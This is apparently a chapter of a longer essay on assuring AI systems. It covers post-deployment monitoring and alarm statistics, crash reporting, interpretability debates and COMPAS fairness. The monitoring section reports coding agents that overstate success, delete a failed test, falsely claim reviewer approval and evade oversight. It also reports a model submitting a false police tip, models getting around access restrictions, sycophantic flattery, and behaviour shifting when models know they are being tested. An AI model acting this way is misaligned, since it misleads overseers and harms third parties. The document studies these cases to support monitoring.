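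### What real use reveals

Monitoring after deployment can reveal situations that nobody thought to include in tests or world models, and it can correct test results that were wrong. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models had lower success rates in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. In this case the tests made the models look worse than they were. Another test could just as easily make a model look better than it is, and developers would find that out only by measuring its behaviour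 in use.

Observing systems in use also reveals specific faults. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. About 2 per cent contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2 per cent a severe case of one evading oversight. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. These findings support monitoring, but also mean that a monitor cannot rely on an agent's account of its own work.

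A staged release limits the harm from faults that appear early. Suppose the insulin pump causes a dangerous low on one day in 1,000. If 100 patients wear it for 30 days, the manufacturer should expect about three lows, and has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If 100,000 patients had started at once, there would have been about 100 lows on the first day. But a fault that occurs on one day in a million would almost certainly not appear in the 100-patient stage, and after release to all 100,000 it would harm a patient about every ten days.

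A developer can withdraw a system quickly when it runs the system on its own computers. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively, then reversed the update within days. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw the model, because other people have copies.

### The parts of a monitoring system

To monitor the pump, the manufacturer needs an outcome to measure, such as the share of days on which a patient's glucose falls below 54, and a baseline, perhaps the share in the clinical trial. Before release, it must also decide how many lows will trigger an alarm. Somebody must have the authority to stop the system when the alarm goes off, and patients need a fallback, such as the simpler controller described earlier or a return to injections.

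The last two are easy to neglect, because a manufacturer whose product has just gone on sale has a strong incentive to look for an innocent explanation for a month of poor results. Konrad and colleagues therefore ask for written thresholds, a named decision-maker and a record of how long it takes to act after a threshold is crossed. Without these, they would refuse authorisation however good the other evidence was.

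### How long an alarm takes

Suppose a hospital uses a model to read scans, and a new scanner raises the model's error rate from 2 to 3 per cent. Radiologists determine the correct answer, or *label*, for 20 scans a day. The hospital wants at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the error rate has not changed, and an 80 per cent chance of catching a rise to 3 per cent.

After n scans at the old rate, the expected number of errors is 0.02 × n, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 × √n. To limit false alarms to 5 per cent, the hospital sets the alarm line 1.645 standard deviations above that number. At the new rate, the expected number is 0.03 × n and the standard deviation is about 0.171 × √n. This expected number has to be 0.84 standard deviations above the alarm line for the count to cross it 80 per cent of the time. The gap between the two expected numbers must contain both margins:

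0.01 × n = 1.645 × 0.14 × √n + 0.84 × 0.171 × √n.

The calculation gives about 1,400 labelled scans. At the old error rate, the model would be expected to make 28 errors on that many scans, and the alarm goes off at 37. Collecting the labels takes 70 days, and in that time the model makes about 14 more errors on the labelled scans than it would have at the old rate. The table gives the same calculation for other changes.

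| Change in error rate | Labelled cases needed | Time at 20 a day | Extra errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 20% | 14 | Under a day | 2 to 3 |
| 2% to 3% | 1,400 | 70 days | 14 |
| 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 8,000 | 13 months | 8 |
| 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 11 years | 8 |

Monitoring therefore catches a sudden collapse quickly but is very slow to catch small changes in rare errors. As the bottom two rows show, when a low error rate doubles, the alarm goes off after about eight extra errors, however low the original rate was. Monitoring can therefore reveal a fault with little harm when each error is a misfiled document, but not when each error is a death.

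Hospitals can detect a rise in errors much sooner if they pool their data. If 100 hospitals use the same model and each monitors it separately, a doubling of the error rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000 takes 11 years to detect and causes about 800 extra errors in total. If they pool their labels, they have 2,000 a day and detect the doubling in 40 days, after about eight extra errors. A regulator that requires hospitals to report outcomes to a common database may prevent more harm than one that requires each hospital to monitor more carefully.

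These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume that the count starts on the day the error rate changes and that the hospital tests only once. A hospital that repeats the test every 70 days has about a 23 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year. Some statistical methods update a running score after every case and control false alarms over time, but no method can detect a small change without enough cases.

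### Late, missing and hidden outcomes

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes current monitoring of clinical AI as manual, sporadic and reactive. Few approved devices have a surveillance plan. The paper recommends that hospitals use statistical tests with known rates of false and missed alarms. Banks already do something similar when they count the days on which trading losses exceed their model's forecast.

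Dolin and colleagues distinguish changes in the data from changes in performance. A hospital can compare this month's patients with last year's without labels, so it can notice within days that they have become older. That is only a warning, because the model may still work well on older patients' scans. A performance test then checks whether accuracy has dropped by more than a clinically meaningful margin. The label-free comparison can also miss a serious change. If a new drug makes insulin act more strongly, an insulin pump's readings and doses may look normal at first even though the same dose has become dangerous. Statisticians call a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes *concept drift*, and detecting it usually requires labels.

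An overall error rate can also hide a change that affects only some patients. Suppose the error rate rises from 2 to 12 per cent for a tenth of patients and stays at 2 per cent for everyone else. The overall rate rises only to 3 per cent, and detecting that rise takes 70 days. A test confined to the affected group would need 35 labelled cases, or about 18 days, but the hospital would have to know which group to watch. If it watches 20 groups, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it should expect an average of one false alarm per round of tests. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control false alarms across many tests, but they regard finding the affected group as an open problem.

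The proposal by Dolin and colleagues would let a regulator see how large a fault might go undetected and for how long. In effect, a test like theirs provides a modest probabilistic guarantee about the alarm, though not about the model. The test still depends on labels, which they acknowledge are often late, expensive or unavailable. They also restrict their argument to models that predict something definite, such as a diagnosis, and leave out language models.

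Late labels add to the harm. If the hospital learns only after 90 days that a scan was misread, the alarm for a rise from 2 to 3 per cent comes after 160 days instead of 70, and the extra errors grow from 14 to 32. Missing labels have a similar effect, since a hospital that reads 200 scans a day but labels only 20 makes ten times as many extra errors as it counts.

Some outcomes can't be monitored because the system's own decisions prevent them. Suppose a lender's model accepts 8,000 applicants and refuses 2,000. The lender's repayment figures would be the same whether 1,900 of the refused applicants would have defaulted or 1,900 would have repaid, because the figures cover only loans that were made. The lender could find out which is true by accepting 100 of the refused applicants at random, but if the model was right, about 95 of those loans would go bad.

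Monitoring can make a medical warning system look less accurate than it is. When a model warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, nurses may intervene and prevent the decline, and a hospital that simply compares warnings with outcomes will count a false alarm. The more declines the warnings help prevent, the less accurate the model appears. The hospital could correct for this by withholding some warnings at random, but few doctors would agree to withhold warnings they believed in.

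People who check the system can stop checking. If the system makes one error in 1,000 cases, a doctor who reviews 20 cases a day will see one error every 50 days on average, and soon learns that agreeing is almost always right. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator who was supposed to take over was looking at a phone. Federal investigators called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

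Complacency among staff who check a system's output can also distort the monitoring data. If the true error rate is 2 per cent and staff catch 90 per cent of errors, they record a rate of 1.8 per cent. If the true rate doubles to 4 per cent while the share they catch falls to 45 per cent, they still record 1.8 per cent, and the increase goes unnoticed. A hospital can guard against this by planting cases with known errors and measuring how many the staff find. Airport security agencies do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags.

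### What crash reports revealed

Much of the monitoring discussed so far is voluntary, but in June 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated cars or advanced driver-assistance systems. The first data, released a year later, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance over about ten months, 273 of them in Teslas. NHTSA warned against using these numbers to rank manufacturers. Teslas transmit crash data automatically, while some other companies often learned of a crash only if a customer complained, so better monitoring made a company look worse. The reports also didn't include the distance driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Researchers could compare Waymo with human drivers because they knew how far its cars had driven.

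Reports of individual crashes proved useful even without a crash rate. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo after reports that included collisions with gates and chains, which a competent driver would be expected to avoid. A year later Waymo recalled software it had already updated in 1,212 cars. This is close to an ideal case for monitoring, because minor collisions exposed a defect before it injured anyone.

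A reporting rule needs a regulator that can check the reports against other evidence, because accurate reports may hurt the company that files them. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA, the federal auto-safety regulator, left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and NHTSA later fined the company $1.5 million.

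### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police an invented witness account of a real unsolved killing. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

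According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found Claude's false tip to the police in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. They then found that their system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

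One false tip is enough to justify action, and the evidence was in the logs from the first night, but nobody identified it as a problem for ten weeks. None of this delay was due to a shortage of data. An automated monitor would not necessarily have caught the problem sooner. If it had looked only for breaches of the instructions, it might have passed the tip, since the instructions allowed forms. The people who wrote the instructions had not foreseen this failure, and a monitor written by the same people could easily have missed it too.

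The case is limited as evidence about products because it happened during internal testing, not customer use. The harm was also small. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judges that the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact". Those cases include models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. But the tip did little damage partly because a spam filter happened to catch it, and a detective might otherwise have spent days looking for a nonexistent witness.

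In response, Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". It is sensible to confirm this before allowing access, and Anthropic could have done so before the tests began. Software that blocked the model from submitting forms could also have prevented the tip, even without monitoring.

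### When monitoring is enough

Monitoring can replace a guarantee when people can tolerate the errors that happen before it detects a fault. Each error must be reversible, or money or an apology must be able to put it right. Someone other than the system must learn the true outcome soon, and there must be enough cases to reveal a fault before the total harm becomes unacceptable. The errors must also happen separately, because if a defect makes every copy fail at once, there are no early failures to learn from. A person must also be able to stop the system without causing more harm than the fault does.

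A program that sorts a company's invoices meets all these conditions, because a clerk can correct a misfiled invoice and a supplier will complain about an unpaid one. The fourth premise is false for such uses. A system that screens orders for synthetic DNA fails the first condition, because nobody can recall a pathogen after its release, and no alarm rule can make up for that.

Tracking near misses makes monitoring somewhat more useful. The pump's manufacturer can count glucose readings below 70, which are much more common and less harmful than readings below 54, and investigate a rise before anyone loses consciousness. This works only if mild and dangerous lows have the same causes. A sensor that suddenly reads far too high could cause a dangerous low with no mild ones before it.

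A limited guarantee can also make monitoring sufficient where it otherwise would not be. If the pump's surrounding software provably keeps active insulin low enough for a patient to counteract with a snack, most of the network's remaining mistakes are recoverable. It would then be acceptable to discover a fault through eight extra episodes of low blood sugar, whereas without that limit the same fault might cause eight patients to lose consciousness before the manufacturer discovered it.

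## Whether reliable results are enough without an explanation or a proof

The fifth premise puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys a system, as with aircraft and medicines. It does not settle what kind of evidence would meet that burden when nobody understands how the system works. Philosophers have mostly debated this question in relation to medicine, and several think good results can be enough.

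### Explanations, proofs and records

People who object to "black boxes" may want an explanation of how a system works, a proof of what it will do, or a record that it has worked. For the insulin pump, an explanation might be that the network gives most weight to the latest glucose reading and some to how fast glucose is changing. A proof might show that a lower reading never leads to a larger dose. A record might be the 10,000 simulated days without a dangerous low.

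Reliable results, explanations and proofs can each exist without the others. Researchers have proved properties of collision-avoidance neural networks whose workings nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century based only on its record, without knowing how it worked. A system can also be fully understood and still have terrible results, such as an insulin pump that gives every patient 2 units an hour, which would injure many of them.

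Much of the philosophical debate is about explanations, but the argument for guarantees is about proofs and failure rates. A successful objection to requiring explanations may therefore not count against requiring guarantees.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made a widely discussed case against requiring explanations. Medicine often relies on treatments whose mechanism is unknown, such as lithium, which psychiatrists have used for decades to stabilise mood. *Putting explainable AI in context* quotes London as calling careful testing of a treatment's practical merits "the most important task" when causal knowledge is fragmentary.

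Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this belief was false.

London rejects the demand for explanations but keeps the burden of proof on the developer. Regulators require trials before a company may sell a drug, and London would similarly restrict each AI system to the tasks it has been tested on. The evidence required for a drug can be modest. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, by the rule of three. Regulators may approve the drug anyway and watch for rarer side effects afterwards. Medicines are therefore a precedent for good performance followed by monitoring. Aircraft are closer to a precedent for guarantees,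 because regulators examine their designs closely, although the fifth premise cites both as if they set the same standard.

The comparison with drugs is weaker for AI models that developers update every few months, because a tablet sold next year contains the same molecule as the one in the trial.

One case from pneumonia care supports both sides. A neural network that predicted which patients would die ranked those with asthma as lower risk than others, because hospitals were sending them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Critics conclude that somebody must be able to interpret the model. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different decision. London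 is right, but a trial of using the model to send patients home might have exposed the danger only by harming them. A doctor who could interpret the model could have noticed the danger beforehand.

London also called a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may reasonably prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box. Their preference can also affect the number of errors. Suppose doctors misread 5 per cent of scans, a black box 4 per cent and an interpretable model 4.3 per cent. If doctors use the black box for only half their cases, the overall error rate is 4.5 per cent, which is higher than if they used the interpretable model for every case.

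### Believing a result and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a more general theory of why a track record can be enough. They call it *computational reliabilism*, and it holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if the system gives trustworthy results most of the time. They propose it as an alternative to the usual way of explaining a complex model, which is to build a second program that describes the first. The user then needs a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque.

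Durán and Jongsma give the example of an AI that calculates doses of chemotherapy. An oncologist could judge its reliability from the developer's checks against known answers and experimental data, tests of whether its results depend on doubtful assumptions, its past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. Reliability also depends on where a system is used. They point out that Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen. They say that their theory does not require transparency, but this seems to contradict their later statement that transparency is "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability.

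A bigger limitation is that a reliable AI is right only most of the time. If it gets 999 doses in 1,000 right, the oncologist has good reason to believe that the next one is right. But if the one wrong dose would kill the patient, giving any dose without a separate check may still be reckless.

Durán and Jongsma accept that a justified belief does not by itself justify an action. Two doctors may both believe a reliable warning that a premature baby will develop sepsis, yet one gives antibiotics immediately while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of their arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, starting with this gap between belief and action. The gap matters for the pump because the regulator needs more than a belief that its next dose is right to decide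 whether patients may wear it.

### Whether people could meet the same standard

In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords called it unacceptable to deploy AI that substantially affects someone's life unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might mean delaying some systems. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) objects that people could not meet this standard either. A loan officer may be swayed by an applicant's clothes, and a judge may settle on an outcome before looking for precedents.

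An empty reason can also impress people. In one experiment, people were more willing to let a stranger push into a photocopier queue if the stranger added "because I have to make copies". Zerilli and colleagues do support a right to an explanation, but of the kind that people give each other. For example, an insurer could tell a driver that driving less at night would have lowered their premium.

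Young (2022) reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the double standard to people's mistaken belief that they understand how other people decide. The double-standard objection is even stronger against a demand for proofs, because hospitals employ surgeons even though nobody can prove that a surgeon will never make a fatal mistake.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill rejects the double standard argument, which he reduces to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to want AI to be more transparent. The second premise looks doubtful, because if judges' stated reasons often conceal their real ones, perhaps courts ask too little of judges. Zerilli and colleagues themselves say that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became far more accurate and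 less discriminatory than people.

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, take a middle position. They agree that it is unfair to compare AI with an ideal diagnosis, because doctors constantly use mental shortcuts. But doctors choose their shortcuts and can abandon any that seem unreliable, so they can take responsibility for the result. Doctors who have to rely on an AI's output have much less choice. Kempt and colleagues conclude that AI should meet a higher standard than doctors do, and should do so once, in a certification process like the one for drugs. They would not certify an AI unless it could be said to outperform people.

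A model also differs from a doctor in ways that have little to do with transparency. Most importantly, a model repeats the same error everywhere. Suppose 2 per cent of doctors misread a certain rare sign of disease. If two doctors read a scan independently, the chance that both miss the sign is one in 2,500. If every hospital uses the same model and the model misreads the sign, every patient who has it gets the wrong answer, and a second opinion doesn't help. Zerilli and colleagues respond that a supreme court's rulings also affect a whole country, and that standards should depend on the stakes and not on who decides. But a model that reads scans for every hospital would then still need to meet a higher standard than any single doctor, because its stakes are far higher. Repetition does have one advantage, since a developer who finds the error can correct it everywhere at once.

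Patients can also question a doctor. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* accepts that the brain is a black box, but notes that people can probe a human decision in conversation. Language models answer questions too, although Konrad and colleagues cite evidence that the models often don't mention hints they have used. People also misreport their reasons, so questions may be useful mainly because they can change the decision. A doctor who hears that a patient has just run ten kilometres can lower the dose, but the network in a pump can't use that information if it has no input for exercise.

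Finally, courts and employers can punish a careless doctor but not a machine. Zerilli and colleagues reply that penalties exist because people's motives can lead them to behave badly, and a machine has no such motives. But the company that sells the machine does, and a rule that sets a standard only for the machine would not change the company's incentives.

### Models that people can read

Sellers' incentives are central to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). A prisoner may spend extra years in jail because of a mistake in a complicated risk score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If each entry has an independent 1 per cent chance of being mistyped,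 about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake.

On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. Because it needs only three facts, the same typing error rate would affect about 3 per cent of forms. A defendant can check the result by hand. The rules also show what the model will predict for every possible person, so in this case the explanation is also a proof of how the model behaves. Neither the explanation nor the proof makes the predictions accurate, and the rules are no better than COMPAS at predicting arrests.

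Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains when interpretable models helped them find errors in the data.

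Rudin argues that an explanation added to a black box afterwards is a poor substitute because it must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Both claims can be true. An explanation that matches the model in 90 per cent of cases may help a doctor with ordinary patients, but it gives little information about rare failures, which could all lie in the other 10 per cent.

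For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin suggests banning black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker alternative would make sellers report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The proposed ban conflicts little with London's argument, because London objects to sacrificing accuracy and the ban would apply only where an interpretable model is just as accurate. How often such a model exists remains in dispute. Rudin had not found a high-stakes use that needed a black box. Risk scores built from a table of facts do not seem to need one, but this is much less clear for scans and free text, where three short rules would not be enough.

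### Licensing experts nobody can inspect

Konrad and colleagues argue that evidence about a system's inner workings should count towards whether people may use it, but should not decide the matter. They call the demand for it to be decisive the *open-box fallacy*, because it confuses explaining a system with authorising a use of it. A surgeon, for example, passes examinations and works under supervision before being authorised to take on a defined role. Reviewers then monitor the surgeon's results, patients can complain or sue, and a professional body can withdraw the licence.

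They also warn that understanding a model may not be enough to control it. In one clinical study they cite, researchers found a 53-percentage-point gap between how well they could detect signs of a hazard inside a model and how well the model's output responded to it.

The comparison with surgeons has weaknesses, however. An examiner can test a sample of a surgeon's skills because a person who performs difficult operations well can usually perform similar, simpler ones. An AI system's abilities can be much less even. In a field experiment, consultants who used an earlier AI model did better on many tasks than consultants without it, but on one task beyond the model's abilities they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Konrad and colleagues take this unevenness as a reason to authorise each use separately. An examination for an AI system also has to cover far more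 of the job than one for a person.

A model's licence may also be harder to withdraw than a person's. If a hospital suspends one surgeon, others can operate, but if a regulator suspends the model that reads scans for a whole region, the hospitals may no longer employ enough radiologists to read them. Regulators may then hesitate to suspend the model, even though they have the legal power to do so.

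The institutions that make it reasonable to trust a surgeon barely exist for AI in some fields. Konrad and colleagues grade five areas of regulation on six conditions, which they call Verification Coverage. Criminal justice scores low on four: independent checks, monitoring, appeal and withdrawal. By their own argument, courts should not rely on risk scores until those conditions improve. They also concede that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, which a good record cannot rule out.

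### What it costs to wait

All these writers expect some evidence before deployment, so they largely accept the fifth premise in a weak form. The premise becomes controversial when the evidence is good but incomplete and the rule is to wait for more. Waiting leaves people with the present system, which also makes mistakes.

Suppose doctors err in 5 per cent of 100,000 cases a year, and an AI system errs in 4 per cent. The doctors make 5,000 errors and the AI 4,000, so a three-year delay costs 3,000 errors. If p is the chance that waiting reveals and prevents a hidden failure, and L is the number of extra errors the failure would have caused, waiting pays only if

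p × L > 3,000.

If the chance of a hidden failure is 10 per cent, a three-year delay is worthwhile only if the failure would cause more than 30,000 extra errors. Monitoring makes that many errors less likely. If it would catch the fault within 70 days, at most about 19,000 cases could go wrong, and the delay would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure exceeded 16 per cent.

The length of the delay matters as much as the decision to wait. A hospital could run the AI alongside its doctors without letting it affect treatment. By the method used earlier to calculate the alarm times, about 2,700 cases with known answers would usually be enough to show that its error rate is below 5 per cent. At 100,000 cases a year, that takes ten days if somebody can establish the right answers immediately. Each further month of waiting results in about 83 more errors, so it is worthwhile only if that month's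 work is likely to prevent more harm than those errors cause. A month spent searching for inputs that make the system fail might be well worth the delay, but three years spent looking for a proof that nobody knows how to construct would be hard to justify.

The calculation assumes that the AI's 4 per cent error rate will hold in use. If distribution shift raises it to 5.5 per cent, each year of delay prevents 500 errors instead of adding 1,000. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose an ordinary error means repeating a scan, while the hidden failure would kill people. Someone who considers one death as bad as 1,000 repeated scans should accept the three-year delay if it prevents more than three deaths on average. Even a small chance of finding one of the most severe failures can therefore justify a long delay.

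The total also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose 90,000 of the cases come from a majority group and 10,000 from a minority, and doctors err in 5 per cent of each. The AI could reach its overall rate of 4 per cent by erring in 3.5 per cent of majority cases and 8.5 per cent of minority ones. Errors would fall from 4,500 to 3,150 in the majority but rise from 500 to 850 in the minority. Using the AI would prevent 1,000 errors overall, but the minority would suffer 350 more, and its members may never have agreed to this trade-off.

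Some people also need more from a decision than a low chance of error. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when hospitals use AI to allocate scarce medical resources. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes a similar problem, in which families often dispute decisions to withdraw treatment because doctors have not made clear whether further treatment would be useless or the hospital is rationing it. Even with a more accurate prediction of death, families would still not know which reason applied.

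## Decisions about individuals: reasons, fairness and appeal

Courts, lenders, employers and welfare agencies make decisions that people may reasonably dispute even when the overall error rate is low. A low error rate gives the people affected neither a reason for the decision nor a way to appeal it, so the institution may instead owe them a guarantee about procedure. Parts of that guarantee are easier to provide than a guarantee of accuracy.

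### A risk score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a COMPAS report that rated Loomis as high risk on all three scales. COMPAS is the proprietary risk score that Rudin criticises. The judge cited the score when ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

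Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, treats the weighting of its factors as a trade secret. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. The court reasoned that he could have challenged any mistakes in the report, because it listed 21 questions and their answers, including that he had 12 earlier arrests. But he could not find out how much those arrests had added to his score, or argue that they had added too much.

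The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report must state that the weighting is secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population. These procedural rules don't limit how often the score is wrong.

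COMPAS is wrong quite often. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) describes an experiment in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed short descriptions of 1,000 real defendants to people recruited online. The participants' pooled answers correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 65.2 per cent for COMPAS, a difference that is not statistically significant. The participants saw only seven facts about each defendant, far fewer than COMPAS uses. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions was as accurate as COMPAS.

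Laypeople predict reoffending less accurately in more realistic conditions. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but noted that its design made the task unusually easy. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges seldom do, and almost half of the defendants reoffended. For violent crime, which only 11 per cent of defendants went on to commit, COMPAS was right in 89 per cent of cases and people without feedback were right in 60 per cent.

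Predicting that nobody will reoffend would also be right 89 per cent of the time, so Lin and colleagues compared rankings as well. In one dataset where participants had fuller descriptions of the offenders, the half they ranked as riskiest included 58 per cent of those who later returned to prison. The half that a standard statistical tool ranked as riskiest included 74 per cent.

There is therefore a case for using such tools. But a defendant whom COMPAS wrongly rates as high risk cannot prove the mistake at the hearing, because the evidence would be what the defendant does over the next two years. Procedural rights protect better against mistakes about the past, such as another person's arrest appearing on the defendant's record.

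### What outsiders can check exactly

Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his gender into account. He argued that it treated being male as a risk factor. The state replied that the program only compared each offender with others of the same gender. They could not settle the matter because the program was secret. Anyone with access could have entered the same record once as a man and once as a woman, then compared the raw scores.

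Some procedural properties of a fixed model can therefore be guaranteed absolutely, even when nobody can guarantee that its predictions are right. The table lists three such properties that a lender might promise.

| Property | How to check it | What could still be unfair |
|---|---|---|
| The same inputs give the same result | Rerun recorded decisions on the approved model | The model could treat everyone equally badly |
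| The model does not use a barred attribute | Confirm that no input contains it, or prove that changing it never changes the result | Another input, such as a postcode, could reveal it |
| A higher income never lowers the score | Read the weights of a simple model, or run a verifier on a network | Income could count for far too much |

These checks are worth making because a trained network can break rules like the one about income, as the collision-avoidance networks did. Credit models usually work from a table of facts, so many are small enough for the same verifiers to check.

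Yet a lender could pass every check and still discriminate. Suppose that 80 per cent of the people in one postcode belong to an ethnic minority, compared with 10 per cent elsewhere, and that the model deducts 50 points for living in that postcode. Changing an applicant's recorded ethnicity has no effect on the score, but most of the people who lose points belong to the minority.

Barring a model from using an attribute can also make its predictions worse. If 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women with a certain record reoffend, a model that ignores gender might give everyone with that record a risk of 50 per cent, which is too high for the women and too low for the men. The Wisconsin court accepted the use of gender for this reason. A verifier can prove that a model ignores gender but not that it should, and nobody has a formula defining a just decision that the verifier could check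 instead.

### Why no score can meet every standard of fairness

One might hope to require statistical fairness between groups instead. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS gave a medium or high risk rating to 45 per cent of the black defendants who did not reoffend, but to only 23 per cent of the white ones. Northpointe replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both were right about the data. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two kinds of fairness conflict, using four quantities for each group:

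- The *base rate*, p, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The *positive predictive value*, PPV, is the share of people labelled high risk who do reoffend.
- The *false-negative rate*, FNR, is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk.
- The *false-positive rate*, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool labels high risk.

They always satisfy the equation

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

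Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 70 per cent and a false negative rate of 30 per cent in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the groups have different base rates.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| People wrongly labelled high risk | 150 | 90 |
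| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 13% |

In both groups the tool identifies 70 per cent of reoffenders, and its high-risk labels are right 70 per cent of the time. But someone who would not have reoffended is more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk in the first group as in the second. To lower the first group's false-positive rate to 13 per cent while keeping its high-risk labels right 70 per cent of the time, the developer would have to let the tool miss 70 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 30 per cent.

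A tool can escape the conflict if the base rates are equal or if it never wrongly labels anyone high risk. Neither is true of COMPAS. In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white ones. Those figures count new arrests, so they may partly reflect how heavily the police patrol different neighbourhoods. If so, black and white defendants with the same label could be equally likely to be arrested but not equally likely to commit a crime.

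Because no tool can guarantee every kind of fairness, someone has to choose which kind to specify. A judge who reads a risk label wants it to mean the same thing for every defendant, while people who would not have reoffended have more reason to care about false positives. Choosing between them means deciding whose protection from error matters more, and a proof can only show that the developer kept to the chosen specification.

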